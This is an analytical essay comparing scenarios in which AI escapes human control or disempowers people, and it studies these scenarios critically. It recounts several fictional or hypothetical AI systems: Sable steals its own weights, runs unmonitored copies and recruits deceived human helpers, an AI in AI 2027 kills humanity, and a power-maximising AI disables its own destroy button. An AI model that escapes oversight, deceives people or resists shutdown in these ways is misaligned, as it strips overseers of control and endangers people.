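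The creatures illustrate Soares and Yudkowsky's point that an AI that valued something people provide would look for a more efficient source of it. Agent-4 seems to have kept a taste for approval from the years when people judged its work, but real people were hard to please and took up space. Like the loyal copies in Carlsmith's example, the creatures want only to perform the function their maker chose for them, which makes them more completely instruments than any human worker in the scenario.

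### Why the AI waits until 2030

Lifland dates the point of no return to the end of 2027, more than two years before the killing. He says the authors did not think hard about the exact delay, but that the AI loses little by waiting and wants to be sure it can manage without people. Ajeya Cotra describes this threshold in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. An AI is self-sufficient if it controls enough mines, factories and robots to maintain itself and keep growing even if a plague killed every human.

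In the scenario, OpenBrain's zones and their Chinese counterparts make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If production then doubled every year, they would have made about 32 million more by mid-2030. If each robot did the work of six people, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, these robots could replace roughly 190 million workers. That is a small part of the world's workforce, but most people work to feed, house, teach or entertain other people, and an AI with no use for people would not need to replace that work. It could therefore become self-sufficient well before robots could do every human job.

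Lifland himself doubts the killing in this ending. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and says that many of the scenario's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's construction a little, but it could move them somewhere out of the way, such as Antarctica. Lifland gives two reasons it might do so. It might have a very slight concern for people, which is the reason Nesov gives, or it might be taking part in *acausal trade* with distant aliens who care about humans. Acausal trade is a kind of bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can each work out what the other would do.

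If Lifland is right, people are more likely to live on after 2029 without power or purpose, as in Tegmark's zoo scenario, but they would lose control just as completely.

### The slowdown ending

The other branch of *AI 2027* begins when the same committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers shut Agent-4 off and build a series of models whose reasoning they can read. The resulting AI follows the instructions of an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Every member can read the others' exchanges with the AI, which makes it harder for one of them to plot against the rest.

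In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, a committee holds power and uses it in a way that is largely good for the world. Most people live well, but their good fortune depends on about twenty others. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, calls this "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, although he thinks the committee is too divided to be crushingly dictatorial.

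The race ending corresponds to loss of control and the slowdown ending to concentration of power. Just two votes separate them, and ordinary people don't decide anything that matters to the outcome in either. Only the slowdown ending leaves human beings who could later choose to share their power.

### Sable and its workforce

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable's makers set it to work overnight on famous mathematical problems, and it uses part of the time to plan. It solves a few modest theorems but avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis because that would attract too much attention.

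Once companies are running copies of it, Sable, unlike Agent-4, escapes. It steals its own program and sets up an unmonitored copy on stolen or diverted computers, while other copies keep working inside the companies. It then gains human helpers by befriending lonely people, bribing researchers and supplying tools to criminals. It earns money by posing as a freelance worker on video calls, and it uses a go-between to install advanced robots in a remote barn. Each helper sees only a small part of what is going on.

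Sable still depends on people to run power stations and computer centres, but some of them could build a rival AI. To prevent this, it releases a virus that gives people up to twelve kinds of cancer about a month after a mild cold. Ordinary drugs are scarce and treat only eight of the twelve. Each patient's best hope is a cure designed by a smaller version of Sable, which first studies the person's genes for an hour. Sable can therefore choose whom to save. After six months a tenth of humanity is dead, including many AI researchers who were at the conference where the outbreak began. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and humanoid robots take over the jobs of the dead.

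Sable gives up part of its workforce to prevent people from building a competitor and to make the survivors depend on it for their lives. The survivors do not know this and believe that the AI is their doctor. Losing workers looks wasteful compared with Thompson's model, in which an AI that needs its workers has a reason to keep them productive, but the taxpayers in that model cannot build a competitor.

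A shrinking population keeps maintaining the world's infrastructure alongside the robots. Three years after leaving its makers' laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself safely. It becomes superintelligent and develops molecular machines within about a week. It then has no use for people. It probably kills them deliberately. Otherwise, they die when waste heat from its reactors boils the oceans or its solar collectors destroy their crops.

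The authors offer only this ending as a prediction. If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They consider it "entirely plausible" that Sable could have gone straight from its first night's work to superintelligence, but thought readers would find this harder to believe. In that faster version, people would not have spent years working for Sable. The book is therefore good evidence that its authors expect people to lose, but only weak evidence that they expect an AI to use people for long.

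Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are slightly less certain about the deaths than the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the book's online supplement, they "mostly" expect a superintelligence to kill people, but allow that it might keep preserved brains or digital records of them.

### Humans who serve ants

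An AI that sincerely served people might still leave them with little say. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* makes this point through a series of invented memoirs, set in a world where ants have somehow aligned humans to serve them. The humans stand for a superintelligence and the ants for us.

In the first memoir, humans get deep satisfaction from building bridges for the ants and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when one wipes out whole colonies. In the second, humans may pursue the same satisfaction however they like, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and kill them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants have become bait in a system that exists to produce satisfied humans, and they could not understand an anteater farm even if someone tried to explain it.

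Later memoirs add restrictions to prevent this. Humans who may only give information cannot explain infection to an ant. Those who may only do things that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from its colony, but they cannot develop a medicine. In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change the anthills. They fill the galaxy with scientists working to protect the ants, which do not know what a planet is. In the seventh, a council of humans debates what the ants would want if they could understand physics.

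In each case the goals officially come from the ants, but the ants direct very little, because the important choices concern things they have no concepts for. People could lose influence this way without any misaligned goal, whereas most of the other scenarios depend on one. It is also harder to determine whether people know their position, because there may be no way of telling them.

How far the argument applies depends on how much more capable the AI is than people. Unlike ants, people can learn new ideas through language, so an AI ten times as capable as a person might be able to explain most of its choices. Conitzer suggests that many researchers who hope to align superintelligence may have in mind a smaller gap than the one between humans and ants.

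### Three stories that each isolate one danger

Fiction can leave out most of the machinery and concentrate on a single relationship between people and machines.

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is about dependence or, in Bales's terms, incapacitation without domination. People live alone in small underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation at the press of a button. The Machine has no goal of its own, and nobody uses it to rule. But no living person understands the whole of it, and when it starts to fail, people get used to spoiled music and foul bathwater. The apparatus that mends the Machine breaks down too, and the people underground die when the Machine stops, though a few people have survived on the surface.

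In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids have orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They apply the last order so strictly that they forbid driving, sport and sharp tools, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. The humanoids want nothing from people except their safety. As in Conitzer's memoirs, people set the goal that now harms them. The humanoids' inventor regrets the rule he gave them, but he built them so well that he cannot change it.

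In Marshall Brain's "Manna" (2003), a fast-food restaurant installs a program that tells each employee through a headset what to do next, one small step at a time. It replaces the managers first, because giving instructions is easier to automate than physical work such as cleaning toilets. The program is far from superintelligent, and the owners set its goal. Other businesses adopt it and share information about workers, so someone who loses one job may be unable to find another. Once robots can do the work, the unemployed are sent to cheap dormitories that they cannot freely leave. A second society in the story shares the benefits of the same kind of technology among its members, so the misery in the first results from who owns the machines.

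*We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, an essay in Live Science, describes an AI that decides deceiving people is safer than fighting them. It gets them to build power plants, make chips and mine rare minerals. Unlike the workers in Manna, who know exactly where their orders come from, these people believe the work was their own idea. That belief would be hard to test, because people already have their own reasons to do all these things.

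### Separating loss of power from extinction

Many discussions treat the loss of human control and the death of humanity as one event. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes:

- Extinction, in which every human being is dead.
- Irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people may survive but can never restore what a viable human future needs.
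- Permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while living in health and comfort.

Extinction and permanent disempowerment need separate explanations. An AI catastrophe ends in extinction only if the harm spreads across the world, people fail to stop it, and every later attempt to survive, adapt or recover also fails. These conditions are hard to meet because people live in many places and circumstances. Permanent disempowerment can happen without a disaster, for example through the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

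People who delegate decisions to an AI are not permanently disempowered if they can still replace it and revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities for any of the three outcomes, and they insist that evidence for one step in a chain is not evidence for the whole chain.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, humanity is permanently disempowered at the end of 2027 and goes extinct in 2030. Someone could therefore accept the first outcome and reject the second, as Lifland is inclined to do. Forster's underground civilisation collapses without humanity dying out. Tegmark's four rulers and Williamson's humanoids cause permanent disempowerment but not extinction. Permanent disempowerment requires fewer things to go wrong than extinction does, so arguments against extinction do little to rule out disempowerment.

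### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since it published the scenario. In 2025, the authors thought artificial general intelligence was most likely to arrive in 2027, but most of them had later median estimates. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four out of five of the futures they considered.

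AI progress was at first slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had moved his forecast for AI good enough to replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's dates barely changed in August.

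METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then calculated that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

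All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

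Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their models may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The revision makes the scenario's timetable for AI research look much more plausible than it did in February, but it is not evidence about what goals such an AI would have or how it would treat people. Because their careful forecast went badly wrong within three months, the team also has reason to expect further surprises, in either direction.

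### What a scenario can show

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of about 35% (0.9¹⁰). With twenty such steps, the probability falls to 12%. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed scenario more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone.

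The sceptics' blog The NESS (2026) considers the basic elements of *AI 2027* individually plausible but the scenario as a whole unlikely. The scenario's authors would mostly agree. Lifland, one of them, calls the order in which OpenBrain tries its safety techniques an "existence proof" that something like it is plausible, but is not at all confident in the particulars.

An outcome can be probable even when any one route to it is improbable, because many routes may lead there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is only partly convincing, because we know how good Stockfish is from a great many games, and nobody has yet played against a superintelligence. The story of Sable does not make their ending more probable, so the case for it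 has to come from the rest of the book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is one of the critiques listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* Its objection applies less to *AI 2027*, which gave dates and numbers that its writers later graded themselves on.

Writing out a whole sequence of events can expose a gap in an argument. *AI 2027* reports that its team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, and that having to be concrete gave them a much better sense of the strategic situation. Someone writing a scenario of AI takeover has to explain details that a general argument can omit, such as who builds the factories or why an AI that has already won would wait two years. Readers can then check whether the explanations fit together.

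A scenario cannot test its own assumptions. *AI 2027* has a quantitative model of how fast AI improves, but none of how likely it is to be misaligned. Lifland says the team's typical view at the start was that AI would be misaligned, and that he is "generally confused" about the chance of alignment going well. The format also makes errors hard to correct. While the team was finishing the story, it became clearer that several companies might be about equally advanced, but they kept a single leader because changing this would have meant rewriting everything that followed. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. A close race would make rule by one small group less likely and might produce several AIs with different goals.

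The European think tank CFG identified 25 factors that could change the course of AI, then built several scenarios from them. Comparing the scenarios makes it easier to see which conclusions depend on a single assumption.

Agreement among the published scenarios is not strong evidence, because the writers read and borrow from one another. Bostrom's example of the vials comes from Yudkowsky, and *AI 2027* draws on the same debates. The scenarios' disagreements may be more useful. They differ most on how long an AI would need human work and on what it would do with people afterwards.

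### The scenarios compared

In the row for Conitzer, the ants stand for people.

| Scenario | Who or what sets the goals? | What do people do? | Do they know their position? | What happens when nobody needs them? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | The AI | Run errands it cannot do itself | No | They die, by attack or loss of habitat | No |
| Tegmark, benevolent dictator | The AI, on instructions from its makers | Live as they like within its rules | Yes | The AI looks after them anyway | No |
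| Tegmark, gatekeeper | People, except on building superintelligence | Run their own affairs | Yes | The AI never needed them | No |
| Tegmark, protector god | People, with hidden guidance | Run their own affairs, as they believe | Mostly not | The AI looks after them anyway | No |
| Tegmark, zookeeper | The AI | Live as curiosities | Yes | They depend on its continued interest | No |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The AI | Approve its plans, then build its factories | They know they are powerless, but not what it wants | It kills them and engineers creatures that approve of its work | Not after 2027 |
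| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A committee of executives and officials | Share in the prosperity, with little say | In outline | They depend on the committee | Only the committee can |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable | The AI | Act as go-betweens, then maintain its infrastructure | No | They die | No |
| Conitzer, humans and ants | The ants in name, their servants in practice | Carry on as before, or serve as bait | No, and nobody could explain it | The humans go on serving them | The ants cannot |
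| Forster, "The Machine Stops" | Nobody | Live alone and exchange ideas | Very few do | The Machine fails and they die with it | No, but a few survive outside |
| Williamson, "With Folded Hands" | The inventor's fixed rule | Almost nothing | Yes | The humanoids keep them safe and idle | No, not even the inventor |
| Brain, "Manna" | The owners | Follow instructions step by step | Yes | They live in dormitories | The owners could, and a few people leave |

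## Whether a caring superintelligence would leave people their agency

In most of these scenarios, people lose out because an AI or its owners pursue something bad for everyone else. A superintelligence that cared about people might not solve the problem. In "With Folded Hands", the humanoids exist only to keep people safe, yet people still lose control of their lives. Perhaps the harm lies in being ruled at all, in which case better goals would not remove it.

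### A kind master is still a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined computers taking control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later said he would be happy with that. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that nobody should be happy to be kept as a pet, however kind the owner.

Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, under which a person is free only if nobody could stop her at will from doing what she wants. This is stricter than the common view that she is free as long as nobody actually stops her. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the person affected, as that person sees them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's example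 of a horse that is not free even though its rider lets it wander wherever it likes, because the rider still holds the reins.

Laws restrict people too, but Pettit thinks they are compatible with freedom if citizens can effectively contest them. Sparrow splits this into two requirements. A government must justify its decisions in terms that citizens accept, and unconvinced citizens must be able to stop it, by overthrowing it as a last resort. A friendly superintelligence could meet the first requirement by asking people what they want and listening to the answers. It would fail the second if it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, which most writers on the subject assume it could.

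A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not satisfy Sparrow either, because it could still harm people if it wanted to. He thinks the AI would have to be unable to act against people's interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent its idea of what is good for people, which might be wrong.

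Domination can affect people even if the ruler never interferes. Sparrow points out that employees learn to guess what their boss wants when the boss can make trouble for them on a whim. People under a superintelligence might try to please it in the same way, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would respond.

If Sparrow is right, people can decide whether to build AI without estimating the odds of making it friendly. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of dying because they normally arrive safely, but they would not board if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived.

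Luck thinks Sparrow's argument proves too much, because it would also apply to God, who, as many philosophers conceive of him, could interfere in anyone's choices and could not be overthrown. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject one of Sparrow's steps. Luck rejects the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts, and argues that an AI that could overrule people would then be better than one that could not. He also mentions parents, who dominate their children and arguably should.

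These examples show that domination can be worth the harm it does, but people still suffer that harm. In the first example, the benefit goes to the aliens. In the second, courts can take children away from abusive parents, and children grow up. A superintelligence would have no court above it, and its subjects might never catch up with it. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

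### How an obedient AI could narrow people's choices

An AI might also leave people with less agency without ever overruling them. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that even a truthful AI that tries to do what people intend would tend to reduce their options, because people's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which increasingly include AI.

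An AI rewarded for satisfying people's wishes can get better at fulfilling difficult requests, or it can get people to ask for easier things. For example, it could persuade a lonely man to settle for an evening of videos, which is easier than ending his loneliness. He may not notice the change, since psychologists have found that people can feel in control of events when they are not.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate part of this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options. The first always pays 1. The others pay 4 a quarter of the time, 10 one time in ten, and 100 one time in a hundred, so each is worth 1 on average. In the first simulation, an AI watched the person make 10,000 random choices and estimated the value of each option. Luck in the recent payouts biased its estimates, so over ten runs it ranked the options best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although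 it had no reason to prefer any of them.

In the next simulation, the value of each of the four options to the person drifted at random, as it might under ordinary outside influences. The person mostly kept using all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it believed the person valued most. Each recommendation raised the value of that option by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. Over 10,000 steps, the person came to choose only one option.

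Such small nudges can matter because they add up, while random pushes mostly cancel out. If each random push has a size of 1, 10,000 of them typically leave an option about 100 from where it started. The same number of nudges of 0.005, all in one direction, move it 50. The AI also nudges the option that is already ahead, which widens the lead.

Giving the AI a fixed picture of the person's original values only partly prevented the narrowing. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any option's value preserved the options, though the researchers call this result trivial.

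The simulation is weak evidence for the larger argument. The researchers built in the effect of recommendations on values, so the AI did not learn that changing people was easier than serving them. The experiments by Williams and colleagues are better evidence that an AI can learn this, since their model learned to talk users out of trips it could not book. The simulated person also never gets bored or resents advice. Because all four options started out equally good, losing three of them did not leave the person worse off. The loss matters only if having options is valuable in itself, and Sparrow and Wozniak disagree about whether it is.

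### The case for handing over

A *handover* is a deliberate transfer of major decisions from people to AI. Davidson defends it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he also doubts that aligned AI would gradually disempower everyone. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could be much better in all these respects, so not handing over control could be a grave mistake. He thinks officials would have a point if they came to see human decision-making as inefficient or a security risk, and compares it to letting a 10-year-old make big decisions.

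Davidson also says that a handover could increase people's effective control. Suppose a city has tried for decades to reduce road deaths without slowing journeys. If an AI takes over the traffic system and achieves this, residents get more of what they wanted. By Chin and colleagues' definition, that is a gain in control, even though residents make fewer decisions. Davidson suggests that everyone could still have a political voice after a handover, through an AI that actively represented their interests.

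Many people are already dominated by employers, officials or relatives whom they cannot resist, and an impartial AI might protect them. Luck points out that Pettit himself wondered whether only "god-like creatures" or "machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of state he hoped for. Keeping people in charge would also harm some of them. If an aligned AI could have prevented a war, those killed in it would have died so that everyone else could stay independent, and probably no one would have asked them.

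This is a strong case if the AI really is aligned. Davidson makes it only where people have strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned.

### Whether people could take power back

People already delegate important decisions without feeling enslaved. Voters generally have to wait for an election to remove a government, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot overrule the surgeon. But a colleague can step in during the operation, and after waking the patient can complain, sue or find another doctor. Most importantly, the surgeon cannot prevent any of this. Delegation therefore requires a way to take power back without the consent of whoever holds it, rather than constant control.

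Suppose a superintelligence runs a country under a constitution that lets citizens vote every ten years on whether it should continue. If it could ignore the result, their right to dismiss it is only a promise by the AI to leave. Even an AI that intended to keep this promise might be so persuasive that nobody voted against it. Voting it out might also be dangerous, because after a few decades nobody would remember how to run the hospitals or the power grid.

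The promise would still be worth something. People are better off under an AI that would step down than under one that would refuse, and Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees. But before handing over power, they would need good evidence that the AI would keep its word, because afterwards it could control much of the evidence they saw. Mitelut and colleagues also question whether delegating nearly all agency could ever be completely safe when the technology has no obvious upper limit. An AI that is safe today may later be replaced by a very different one, or turn itself into one.

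A gradual handover would let people enforce their right to take power back. They could give an AI one area at a time, stay trained to do the work themselves, and keep rival systems ready to replace it. This would reduce some of the speed and quality that make a handover attractive. It would work only while the AI was not strong enough to defeat the people and rival systems together, so it suits today's AI and its near successors better than a superintelligence.

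### The dispute over consent

People now argue publicly about handing control to AI. Ruxandra Teslo's essay *Handing over humanity* (2026), published on 11 November, recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found that many people there thought this way.

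Teslo also discusses Scott Alexander's recent essay "Against Against Handover", which describes several versions of the idea. She reads him as favouring the one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. She asks how anybody could be sure the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

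Teslo's evidence about opinion in San Francisco is anecdotal, and she notes that people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects. But her question about consent does not depend on how common the view is. Davidson's argument is mainly about whether an AI would decide well. Even if it would, a few companies could still have imposed the handover on everyone else without their consent. If the handover were permanent, even a unanimous vote would not fully answer her question, because the handover would also bind people not yet born.

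### How well assistants support their users' agency

Some researchers have tried to make human agency something developers can measure and design for. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define it as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support agency, using 500 simulated requests for each kind. OpenAI's model o3 graded each answer, starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

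| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even when it costs money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
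| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25.1%. Newer models improved on some behaviours but not others. The newest models in the study scored 62% to 81% on asking questions, much higher than most older ones. But scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores describe AI as it was in 2025.

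People can disagree about what counts as supporting agency. In the tests of important decisions, users say they want the model to decide for them, citing reasons such as stress. A model that refuses gets a high score, even though it has overridden the user's choice to delegate. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such cases and discourage developers from treating the scores as targets. In a check with 468 human raters, o3's scores agreed with the average human score better than individual raters agreed with one another, but this partly reflects how much the raters disagreed. Each test was also a single request, so it could not detect reliance that builds up over months.

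### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can support its user's agency while reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this *bystander disempowerment* in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They studied it in simulated five-by-five grids containing an assistant, the user it helps and a bystander. The user and the bystander try to reach goals that boxes may block, and the assistant can move the boxes.

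Yang and colleagues measured a person's *empowerment* by how strongly their actions affected the situation three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this measure was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped achieve it. The table shows how often each kind of assistant disempowered the bystander across 100 layouts at each level of ability.

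| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had a reason to harm the bystander. One stayed on the bystander's goal, and another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. In the last row, assistants that pursued the user's goal often froze a bystander who moved near the user. The researchers suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistants had learned to expect a bystander who moved at random, so they had less to gain from freezing anyone.

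The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers also had to decide how much weight to give each person, and they chose equal weights without a correct answer to guide them.

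A 25-square world is weak evidence of how often this happens in real life, and the simulated bystanders could not complain or adapt. But the mechanism requires only that people share limited space or resources. A superintelligence that cared deeply about one person, company or country could greatly reduce everyone else's agency, even if it did not dislike them.

### An AI that maximises human power

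Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making everyone's power the AI's goal. The AI would not need to know what anybody wanted. It would calculate how well each person could achieve any of a wide range of possible goals:

W = log₂ [ sum over possible goals of V^ζ ]

V is the person's chance of reaching a goal if they try, allowing for human mistakes. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. The paper suggests a value of 2. The result is in bits.

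Suppose a parcel driver can choose between two shifts, each of which leads to a different round. He can reach either round with a chance of 1. Squaring these chances and adding them gives 2, so his power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Now suppose that each shift leads to one of two rounds, decided by a coin toss, with four different rounds in all. He can reach any given round with a chance of only one half. The squared chances now add up to 4 × (½)² = 1, so his power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. He has more possible outcomes than before but less power over which one he gets.

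The AI must then combine everyone's power into one score. Leaving out a further adjustment, the score in the 2025 paper is minus the sum of 2^(−W) over all people, where W is a person's power in bits. Two people with one bit each give a score of −½ − ½ = −1. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes −1. The other person's contribution is always negative, so no gain in their power can make up for the loss.

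This protection can fail when two or more other people gain power. Three people with one bit each score −1.5. Taking one person's last choice and giving the other two enormous power would bring the score close to −1, which is an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows that changing the formula to 2^(−ξW) protects a person's last choice against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with one bit each. Protecting it against gains by eight billion people would require a ξ of about 33. Somebody has to choose ξ, which determines how far the AI may sacrifice one person's agency for others.

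In a small simulation, a robot that followed the 2025 version learned to help a person stuck behind a locked door without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. The mathematics also predicts that such an AI would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one example from the 2026 paper, people give the wrong command 10% of the time, and the AI waits for an order and one confirmation before it acts. It eventually obeys, because otherwise the person would not really have the choice.

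Other predictions are less welcome. The AI might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. For most settings of the model, an AI with a pause button and a destroy button would disable only the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help, which would count as a loss of human power.

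The AI would therefore remove people's last means of getting rid of it for the sake of their own power. It would do so because V depends on what the AI expects to do, and an AI that expects to be helpful counts its help as part of people's power. Oberman's measure instead assumes the worst possible advice, so it would count this dependence as a loss. Pettit would presumably say that these people have many options but still have a master.

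Heitzig and Potham suggest a change that would bring their measure closer to Oberman's. Developers could make the AI assume a small, constant risk that it will start acting at random, or even minimising human power. It would then have a reason to reduce people's dependence on it and to protect them against its own failure. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent attempts to break their whole approach, because an AI with an overly optimistic model of the world could wrongly believe that people were powerful.
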